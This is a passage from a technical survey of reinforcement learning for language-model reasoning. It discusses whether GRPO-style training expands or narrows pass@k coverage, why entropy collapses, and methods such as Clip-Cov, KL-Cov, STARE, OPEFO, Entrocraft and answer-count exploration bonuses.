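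It is unclear how strictly they read the solutions. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct reasoning is for a problem about the possessions of 900 townspeople. It uses the right formula, but gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct.

Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with *distillation*, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and imitated DeepSeek-R1, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, applying supervised fine-tuning and DAPO to the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same dataset. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than fine-tuning with a single attempt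 (40.8% against 36.0%), but with 256 attempts fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. Across six benchmarks, fine-tuning never reduced coverage, while DAPO reduced it on four. Given solutions to learn from, the same base model therefore reached wider coverage than it did with DAPO.

### What follows if the view is right

If the view is right, larger groups of samples and bonuses for unusual answers might recover solutions that the base model produces once in a thousand attempts, but they would not add reasoning that the base model never generates. That would have to come from outside the model's own samples, through better pre-training, a teacher's solutions or feedback from an environment.

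Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to the enormous number of possible texts. A game-playing program can start from random moves and still win occasionally, whereas random text almost never solves a maths problem. Reinforcement learning on language models works only because pre-training has already made sensible responses more likely. A response far from the pre-trained distribution is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training pushes the policy back towards responses that were already likely. They do not regard the limit as permanent, and suggest better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to overcome it.

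Even if the limit is real, it doesn't explain why their own run levelled off. After 450 steps, test accuracy was 28.3%, about 41 points below the share of problems the base model could solve in 256 attempts. Some of the base model's solutions may have been guesses, which no training could make reliable, but guesses are unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

### Sound reasoning or lucky answers

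The most direct reply is that pass@k at large k counts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a sample as a success only if its chain of thought (the written reasoning) is also correct.

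They applied CoT-Pass@K to DAPO-32B and its base model, which Yue and colleagues had also tested. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model gained little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions too, and it gained nothing on Minerva.

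The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that checked each solution several times. Wen and colleagues read some of its verdicts on difficult problems and found them reliable. The judge may still be more likely to accept a trained reasoning model's long, explicit solutions than a base model's terser ones. A few wrong verdicts can greatly affect the result, because one success in 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved.

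They also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning. Suppose that 20% of responses reason soundly, that sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound reasoning does so 30% of the time. In a large group, a sound response then has an average advantage of +0.97 and an unsound one −0.24, so training shifts probability towards sound reasoning. The proof is compatible with the view it is meant to rebut, because the sound responses must already be in the sample. The shift was incomplete in practice. After 180 steps of their DAPO run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

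### Longer and larger training runs

Another reply is that the runs Yue and colleagues examined were too short and too narrow. Researchers at NVIDIA made this case with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To prevent an early plateau, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.2, raised the upper clipping bound to 0.4 and kept a very small KL penalty. Whenever progress stalled or scores fell, they reset the penalty's reference to a recent copy of the policy, as DeepSeek-R1's training had done at fixed intervals.

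Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic-puzzle gain came from formatting, since the original model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. On harder puzzle categories the model often made little progress, which *Scaling Up RL* attributes to missing skills or background knowledge that further fine-tuning data might supply. This is close to what Yue and colleagues would predict. *Scaling Up RL* does not report coverage at large k.

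Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the NVIDIA run, tested the original model and two ProRL models on 3,404 questions, allowing up to 8,192 attempts each in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Some of the gains in reliability were large. On one graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, against 12% for the original, though both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a few tasks, including one with 20-vertex graphs, the first ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts.

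Sampling noise alone would move some questions in each direction, so the imbalance matters more than either count. The imbalance was much smaller in bigger models. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23, and another gained 8 and lost 23.

Lucky guesses make the mathematical results hard to interpret. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 25. With that many attempts, a model that guesses the right number once in 1,000 tries is almost certain to get the problem right at least once. ProRL's final answers had also become much less varied, which reduces the chance of a lucky guess, so some of the lost coverage may be lost guesses. Outside mathematics, the second ProRL model also lost more questions (113) than it gained (39), although lucky guesses are possible on some of those tasks too.

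All this evidence comes from fairly small models. Yue and colleagues tested open models available in 2025, the largest with 32 billion parameters. AI systems of 2026 have proved long-open conjectures, so whatever limited those models does not limit all AI systems. The developers of the newer systems have published little about the training, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from stronger base models, more reinforcement learning, better exploration, solutions written by other models or heavy search during use.

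### Problems just out of reach

With public models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what pre-training covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pre-training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on easier or harder problem sets and counted a solution only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

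On problems within the pre-training range, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. The models had no teacher, so they had learned from their own successes to combine familiar steps into longer solutions.

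In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often pre-training included simple problems set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, GRPO failed to carry the model's skills over to the new context. At 1% it succeeded, even on the longest problems. The base model thus had to be familiar with the steps, but it did not limit what GRPO could build from them. It is uncertain whether the same holds for large models, whose skills are less easily separated into steps.

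The experiments suggest training on problems that a model can solve but rarely does. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine this idea with imitation of a teacher model. They sample each training problem up to 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. The teacher then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves very rarely or not at all. The model learns to imitate these solutions, then trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current level. They run the whole procedure three times.

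Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than for the base models and 10.3 points higher than for plain GRPO. Each model's average pass@1 also rose. In 538 cases, a base model had failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

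These results show that a pipeline containing outcome-reward training can extend coverage. They are still consistent with Yue and colleagues' explanation that new reasoning has to come from outside the model, because a teacher supplied some here. Cai and colleagues compare their method only with the base model and plain GRPO. Without a run that stops after imitating the teacher, or one that uses the curriculum with no teacher, we can't tell which part of the method produced the gain. The teacher's examples were also few for such a large effect, at most 103 per model, so they may have drawn out abilities the models already had instead of teaching new ones.

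Some of the baselines also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 78.2% of MATH500 in 256 attempts per problem, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 99.2% for an older DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. A limit on response length or a formatting problem may have held the base model back. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer properly. Plain GRPO, with no teacher, raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. A low baseline seems the more likely explanation for this gain, which would otherwise count against Yue and colleagues.

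### Evolution strategies compared with GRPO

The six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared all reinforce sampled responses token by token. If a different kind of algorithm keeps the coverage that GRPO loses, the loss cannot be due to the base model alone. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested *evolution strategies* (ES), which never compute a gradient. At each step, ES makes 32 copies of the model with small random changes to all the parameters, scores each copy by the rewards its answers earn, and moves the original model towards the changes that scored best. They gave GRPO the same amount of computation and used groups of eight responses.

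They trained three models on GSM8K and averaged the results over six benchmarks. They trained a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on harder problems and averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1: base / GRPO / ES | Pass@32: base / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
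| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

GRPO always did better than ES at one attempt but worse at 32. After training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. The margins are small, and 32 attempts are too few to show what a model can solve at all. The GPQA benchmark has four answer options per question, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. Pass@32 on GPQA therefore mostly reflects how much the guesses vary, yet GPQA accounts for nearly half of the Llama model's gain over its base.

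ES also improved accuracy less, so it may have kept more coverage because it changed the model's behaviour less. A run that used ES for the first half of the updates and GRPO for the second helps separate the two explanations. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it reached 52.3% at one attempt and 79.2% at 32, the best coverage of any method on that model. GRPO alone reached 52.9% and 78.0%. On the other three models, the same sequence did worse than the base model at 32 attempts, so running ES first is not a general remedy. ES on its own had a more consistent advantage, which suggests that GRPO causes part of the lost coverage. Researchers who change the objective to reward pass@k directly also assume this.

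## The view that lost entropy causes the plateau, and methods that control entropy

Many researchers blame the loss of policy entropy for whatever part of the lost coverage GRPO causes. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They argue that training trades entropy for accuracy at a predictable rate, so accuracy stops rising once the entropy runs out. They accept that there is a ceiling like the one Yue and colleagues describe, but attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. If they are right, slowing the loss of entropy should let the same model improve for longer.

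### Accuracy as a function of entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average over 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

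Within a run, accuracy on validation problems, R, closely followed policy entropy, H:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy, e^H is 1, so the predicted ceiling on R is b − a. With the illustrative values a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, accuracy is 33.5% at an entropy of 0.5, 38.9% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. A run whose entropy has already fallen to 0.1 can therefore gain only about one more percentage point, however long it continues.

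Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Training Qwen2.5-7B with three algorithms that calculate advantages differently, including GRPO, produced the same curve. The formula's constants changed smoothly with model size, so small models could be used to estimate a larger model's ceiling.

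A good forecast doesn't show that low entropy stops the improvement, because a policy that shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones becomes more accurate and less random at the same time. Accuracy and entropy would therefore change together even if neither limited the other. Several later experiments also provide evidence against entropy as the cause. Cui and colleagues doubt that their formula applies universally, because runs with other models, or with solutions that the policy did not write, have shown different entropy patterns.

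### Why entropy falls

The direction in which entropy moves depends on whether an update favours tokens that were already likely. Consider a single next-token choice, where token i has logit zᵢ and probability pᵢ. The entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and a small increase in zᵢ changes it at the rate −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H). If an update changes each logit by Δzᵢ, the total change is, to first order,

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i\,(\log p_i + H)\,\Delta z_i = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p,\ \Delta z)$$

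The second step holds because the probability-weighted average of log p is −H. The covariance uses the same weights. When the update mostly raises the logits of likely tokens, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

If there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.325 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Raising the likely token's logit by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.937 and 0.063, and entropy falls to 0.236. Raising the rare token's logit by 0.5 instead changes them to 0.845 and 0.155, and entropy rises to 0.431. The covariance is +0.099 in the first case and −0.099 in the second, so the approximation predicts entropies of 0.226 and 0.424, which are close to the actual values for such a large step.

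In the simple policy-gradient model with a separate logit for each option, an average update changes zᵢ by ηpᵢAᵢ, where Aᵢ is the average advantage of responses that use token i. Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens also tend to have high advantages. This is usual for a pre-trained model, whose likely continuations are more often right than its unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance between likelihood and advantage while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single option. It stayed positive throughout and was larger when entropy fell faster. It was also larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness.

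The derivation also shows that learning doesn't have to reduce entropy. If a policy uses a weak strategy 99% of the time and a better one 1% of the time, shifting probability to the better strategy raises entropy until the split is even. A steady fall in entropy means training is mostly strengthening choices the model already preferred.

### Entropy bonuses

The classical remedy is to add a bonus αH to the objective, where H is the policy's entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus raises the logit of every token whose log-probability is below the average and lowers the others, whether or not the rare tokens make sense. A policy that chose uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.9 nats and write gibberish. Reasoning models often start training at around 0.3 nats, so nearly all the entropy that a bonus could add is useless.

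Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for the entropy bonus. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus hardly affected entropy, and at 0.01 entropy grew out of control. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

An entropy bonus that is too strong can also narrow coverage. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* reports experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in which a coefficient of 0.01 made entropy and response length surge after about 400 steps. The best checkpoint from that run averaged 47.8% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for GRPO, but its pass@32 on AIME 2024 was only 50.1%, compared with 59.8% for GRPO. If the extra randomness had produced useful alternatives, pass@32 should have gained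 the most.

Adaptive versions of the entropy bonus change its coefficient during training to keep entropy above a threshold. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests one whose threshold is the model's entropy before training, 0.3657. Adapting the coefficient avoids guessing the right value in advance, but the bonus still doesn't distinguish promising alternatives from meaningless ones.

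### How clipping affects entropy

GRPO's clipping rule removes the benefit of changing a token's probability beyond a fixed ratio, which restricts rare tokens far more than common ones. With the usual setting of 0.2, raising a token's probability from 0.01 improves the objective only until it reaches 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so clipping never restricts its increase because a probability can't exceed 1.

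DAPO therefore raises only the upper setting, to 0.28, which moves the rare token's limit to 0.0128. If every batch contained a success that used the rare token and raised its probability exactly to the limit, the probability would rise from 1% to 50% in 22 batches with a setting of 0.2 and in 16 with 0.28. Actual updates can fall short of the limit or overshoot it.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy because language models are nearly certain about most tokens. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of the positions in its responses to GSM8K problems before training, and at 92% after 360 steps. A token at 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, and it has to lose 0.18 of probability to reach the lower one, whereas a token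 at 0.01 has to lose only 0.002. Most clipped tokens are therefore rare. The upper limit reduces entropy by stopping rare tokens in successful responses from becoming more likely, while the lower limit preserves it by stopping rare tokens in failed responses from becoming even less likely.

To separate the effect of clipping on entropy from that of learning, Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards, which contain no information about correctness. With both clipping limits set to 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. They also took a model partway through training on real rewards and gave copies of it the same next update under different clipping rules. Switching on the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and switching on the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. The upper limit has the stronger effect, so symmetric clipping reduces entropy overall.

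With real rewards, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each rule and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Clipping rule | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit improved pass@32 by five points and left accuracy about the same. Across 15 clipping settings on a smaller model, entropy correlated with pass@32 but showed no clear relationship with accuracy. These experiments support the claim that keeping more entropy can preserve coverage without raising the accuracy of a single attempt, which is narrower than the claim Cui and colleagues make.

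But clipping is not the main reason that entropy collapses. Entropy fell in Park and colleagues' runs on real rewards even without the upper limit. It also collapses when training makes only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect and DAPO's change to the clipping rule therefore can't help. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* compared this *strict on-policy* form of GRPO with the more common form, which makes eight updates per batch. Entropy in both started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

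### Holding back a few tokens

Cui and colleagues propose two methods that act on the covariance directly. Both start by giving each token in a batch a score:

$$c_i = (\log p_i - \overline{\log p})\,(A_i - \bar{A})$$

The bars denote averages over all tokens in the batch, so the average score is the covariance between log-probability and advantage. A few tokens dominate this average. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.003, but the highest-scoring 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

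*Clip-Cov* randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5, equal to 0.02% of the batch, and ignores their gradients. *KL-Cov* takes the highest-scoring tokens and penalises the policy for changing their probabilities from what they were when it sampled the responses. It applies the penalty to 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

When entropy is around 0.3, both methods act almost entirely on unlikely tokens in wrong responses and keep the update from suppressing them, much as the lower clipping limit does. Likely tokens in correct responses also have positive scores, and reinforcing them reduces entropy, but their scores are small. A token the policy was certain to choose has a log-probability of 0, and the batch average is roughly −0.3, so the first factor in the score is at most about 0.3. The largest advantage in a group of eight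 is 2.65, so the score can't go much above 0.8. An unlikely token in a wrong response can score far higher because both factors are negative. With a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −1, its score is about 4.3. Limiting the suppression of these tokens could protect a new way of solving a problem when its first attempts mostly fail.

Cui and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on the DAPO mathematics dataset, with eight responses per problem and eight updates per batch. The averages cover seven benchmarks:

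| Method | Average, 7B | Average, 32B | AIME 2024, 32B | AIME 2025, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with the upper setting at 0.28 | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

KL-Cov improved on GRPO by an average of 2.0 points in the smaller model and 6.4 in the larger one, and Clip-Cov by 1.8 and 4.5. It is unclear which method did better, because the printed averages don't match the individual scores. A plain mean of the seven benchmark scores gives Clip-Cov gains of 2.7 and 5.5, which would put it ahead of KL-Cov in the smaller model. On AIME 2024, raising the upper clipping setting improved the 32-billion-parameter model nearly as much as KL-Cov did. But Cui and colleagues report that runs with the higher setting later became unstable and lost accuracy.

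Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov each have a setting that controls how much entropy remains, but Cui and colleagues found no relationship between that amount and accuracy. This fits poorly with the idea that training raises accuracy by using up entropy, because keeping more entropy should then allow higher accuracy.

Clip-Cov can also fail in long runs. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 after 3,600 steps but 0.2% after 4,000. The model had begun writing until it reached the length limit, and the share of responses with an answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response then failed, so most groups had identical rewards and gave no training signal. Without differences in advantage, Clip-Cov also had no high-scoring tokens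 to act on, and the model never recovered.

### Concentrating on uncertain tokens

Other methods leave the overall level of entropy alone and change how much the update learns from tokens where the policy was uncertain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, observed that entropy is high at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and in passages where a model checks or corrects itself. They add a term to the advantage that depends on the entropy Hₜ at each token:

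$$A'_t = A_t + \min\!\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

Because κ is greater than 1, the extra term is always smaller in magnitude than the advantage. Training therefore still reinforces tokens in correct responses and discourages tokens in wrong ones.

Suppose α = 0.4 and κ = 2, and four tokens are equally likely, so the entropy is 1.39. At that token, a correct response's advantage of +0.38 rises to +0.57, and a wrong response's advantage of −0.38 rises to −0.19. At a nearly certain token with an entropy of 0.02, the advantage rises by only 0.008. So where the policy had real alternatives, it learns more from correct responses and less from wrong ones.

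This differs from an entropy bonus because the update treats Hₜ as a constant, so it does not directly reward higher entropy. It can even make the policy settle on a successful choice sooner by reinforcing that choice more strongly. Related methods reward whole responses that have high perplexity under the model.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) takes a more drastic approach, applying the update only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Most tokens complete a word, a formula or a familiar phrase and offer no real choice, so excluding them may remove noise from the update. In the divisibility problem, the update would include the point where the model chooses between inclusion–exclusion and counting in blocks, but not the digits of 333 once it had written the division. However, the tokens that remain also have the most entropy to lose, so the rule doesn't prevent a collapse.

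Published comparisons show modest gains from both ideas. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 43.8%, an entropy bonus 46.2%, KL-Cov 46.4% and DAPO 47.2%, and the entropy-shaped advantage and training on high-entropy tokens both averaged 47.9%. When Luo and colleagues trained the same model themselves using GRPO with dynamic sampling and no KL penalty, it averaged 49.1%, more than any of these. Differences in data and training settings can therefore matter more than the choice among these methods.

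### Steering entropy during training

The methods described so far raise entropy or slow its fall without setting its final level. Several methods from 2026 measure entropy and correct it during training.

STARE, introduced by Luo and colleagues, holds entropy near a target, usually 0.3. When a batch's average entropy is below the target, STARE finds the least likely 10% of tokens in responses with positive advantages and multiplies their advantages by 1.1. In a group of eight responses with one success, this raises their advantages from +2.65 to +2.91. When entropy is at or above the target, STARE runs ordinary GRPO.

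Such a small change can be enough because the effects of individual tokens on entropy nearly cancel. Reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy and reinforcing a rare one raises it, while discouraging either has the opposite effect. If advantages were unrelated to how likely the tokens were, these effects would average to zero at first order. Entropy falls because of a small remainder, and a slight reweighting can reverse the sign of that remainder. In tests without the target, a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the collapse, 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily, and 2 or more made it diverge. With the target, every multiplier from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy in the intended range.

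In a run of 5,000 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the GRPO baseline's entropy approached zero within the first 1,000 steps, and its AIME accuracy peaked at about step 1,000. STARE's accuracy kept rising until the end of the run. STARE averaged 54.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for the baseline. Across five other settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and one tool-use task, STARE scored 3.4 to 5.9 points higher. Both methods made one update per batch, so clipping did not contribute to the difference.

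The long training run is a good example of premature convergence, but it doesn't establish that entropy caused it. STARE also gives extra weight to unlikely steps in correct responses, which directly favours unusual successful solutions and could help even if the level of entropy made no difference.

*On-policy entropy flow optimisation* (OPEFO) aims to keep entropy from changing at all. For each token, it uses the first-order formula to estimate whether the update will raise or lower entropy, and by how much. It then adds up the estimated increases, I, and the estimated decreases, D, and calculates

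$$\lambda = \frac{D - I}{D + I}$$

The method multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. If the increases total 1 and the decreases total 3, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. The method recalculates λ for every batch and makes one update per batch.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* reports these averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

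| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| OPEFO, one update per batch | 52.4 | 51.9 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came from making one update per batch, along with a higher learning rate. Entropy still collapsed as it had before, so something other than entropy must have limited the ordinary GRPO runs.

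The remaining gain of about two points is hard to interpret. λ was positive throughout training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but averaged only 0.001, so OPEFO typically changed update weights by about 0.1%. A fixed λ of 0.001 gave 49.8%, slightly below GRPO with one update per batch. The adaptive version may have done better because of short periods when λ was much larger, and some of the gain may be chance variation between runs. Coverage changed little, with pass@32 on AIME 2024 at 62.4% for OPEFO and 61.3% for GRPO with one update per batch.

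*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Entrocraft, a method that lets entropy fall on a schedule. Entrocraft sets a range for entropy at each point in training. If entropy drops below the range, it discards all responses with positive advantages and learns only from failures. If entropy rises above the range, it discards those with negative advantages. When entropy is within the range, it uses every response.

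For example, if seven of eight responses are correct and entropy is too low, the program trains only on the wrong one, whose advantage is −2.65. Discouraging a likely response spreads its probability over alternatives and raises entropy. Reinforcing a likely response has the opposite effect. The policies in Li and colleagues' runs gave higher probability to correct responses than to wrong ones, which explains why entropy fell under GRPO even though the advantages in each group sum to zero.

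When Li and colleagues held the target at 0.5, entropy began to fluctuate sharply after about 200,000 training samples, and accuracy dropped. They attribute this to the method learning only from failures, which had become rare by then. Runs were more stable when they lowered the range from 0.6–0.7 at the start to 0.1–0.2 at the end. Lowering it linearly worked slightly better than following a cosine curve.

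They used the straight-line schedule in a long run on Qwen3-4B-Base, with these average accuracies:

| Training samples | MATH-500: GRPO / Clip-Cov / Entrocraft | AIME 2025: GRPO / Clip-Cov / Entrocraft |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 75.2 / 76.5 / 76.9 | 9.9 / 10.9 / 13.1 |
| 200,000 | 75.4 / 78.1 / 78.9 | 10.1 / 12.5 / 14.2 |
| 300,000 | 75.6 / 79.7 / 79.3 | 9.6 / 14.2 / 14.8 |
| 400,000 | 76.6 / 77.5 / 79.9 | 9.4 / 15.0 / 16.2 |

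GRPO barely improved after the first 100,000 samples, whereas Entrocraft gained three points on each benchmark. Clip-Cov kept pace for most of the run, then lost two points on MATH-500 when its entropy grew out of control. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit also raised scores steadily, to 78.8% on MATH-500 and 13.6% on AIME 2025.

The size of Entrocraft's advantage is less certain. In shorter runs, it raised the average over three benchmarks by 6.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.9 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.2 for the 14-billion-parameter one. With Entrocraft, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way (53.5% against 51.9%), which suggests the smaller model's result was partly due to luck or better tuning. Li and colleagues claim a 50% improvement in pass@32 on AIME 2025 in their introduction, but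 their detailed results show an increase from 40.0% to 46.7%, or from 12 to 14 of the 30 problems.

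## Bonuses for final answers seldom given before

Controlling entropy keeps a policy's choices varied but doesn't use any record of what the policy has already tried. In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that randomness is therefore often not enough, because once training drifts into a particular error, the policy keeps making it in slightly different words. *Directed exploration* keeps a record of past attempts and rewards the policy for departing from them.

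Avoiding answers already found to be wrong could greatly reduce the number of attempts a policy needs to find the right one. Suppose a policy gives one of 20 wrong answers to a problem 99.9% of the time and the right answer 0.1% of the time. Random sampling takes 1,000 attempts on average to find the right answer, and nearly all of them repeat earlier wrong answers. A policy that never repeated a wrong answer would need at most 21 attempts.

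### Counting answers instead of texts

The standard method of directed exploration comes from bandit problems. An *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and selects the arm with the highest score. A common bonus is √(2 log t / n), where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number for that arm. Suppose that after 1,000 pulls, one arm has paid out on 60% of 900 pulls and another on 50% of 100 pulls. Their scores are 0.72 and 0.87, so the rule selects the second arm, which might still be better. An arm's bonus shrinks each time it is pulled, and the rule gradually settles on the best arm.

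Counting whole reasoning texts in this way would not work, because almost every text would have a count of one and earn the same bonus. At an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, a 1,000-token response is one of roughly e³⁰⁰, or 10¹³⁰, texts of similar probability.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count final answers instead. They found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even in large samples from their base models, counting mathematically equivalent answers as one.

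### How lost variety spreads to unsolved questions

Song and colleagues first tested how well ordinary GRPO searches its own training questions. Ten passes through the data with 16 responses per question produce 160 responses to each question, so they compared such a run with 160 responses per question from the unchanged base model. They made this comparison at every stage of training for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Base, using an easy dataset (the 7,500 MATH training questions) and a medium one (3,840 questions from DAPO).

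GRPO solved new questions faster than the base model at first, but then slowed and ended with fewer solved. A question counted as solved if any response so far was correct, so later forgetting cannot explain the shortfall.

GRPO gets no reward signal from an unsolved question, because every answer sampled for it has been wrong. Updates on other questions must therefore have changed how the policy answers the unsolved ones. Otherwise it would still answer them as the base model does, and GRPO would not fall behind the base model. Song and colleagues also found fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions during training than in the base model's samples. They call this the *transfer of diversity degradation*.

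Both measurements have weaknesses. The base model's answers are more varied, so they are more likely to include a lucky guess. The two sets of unsolved questions also differ, and some questions naturally lead to more distinct answers than others.

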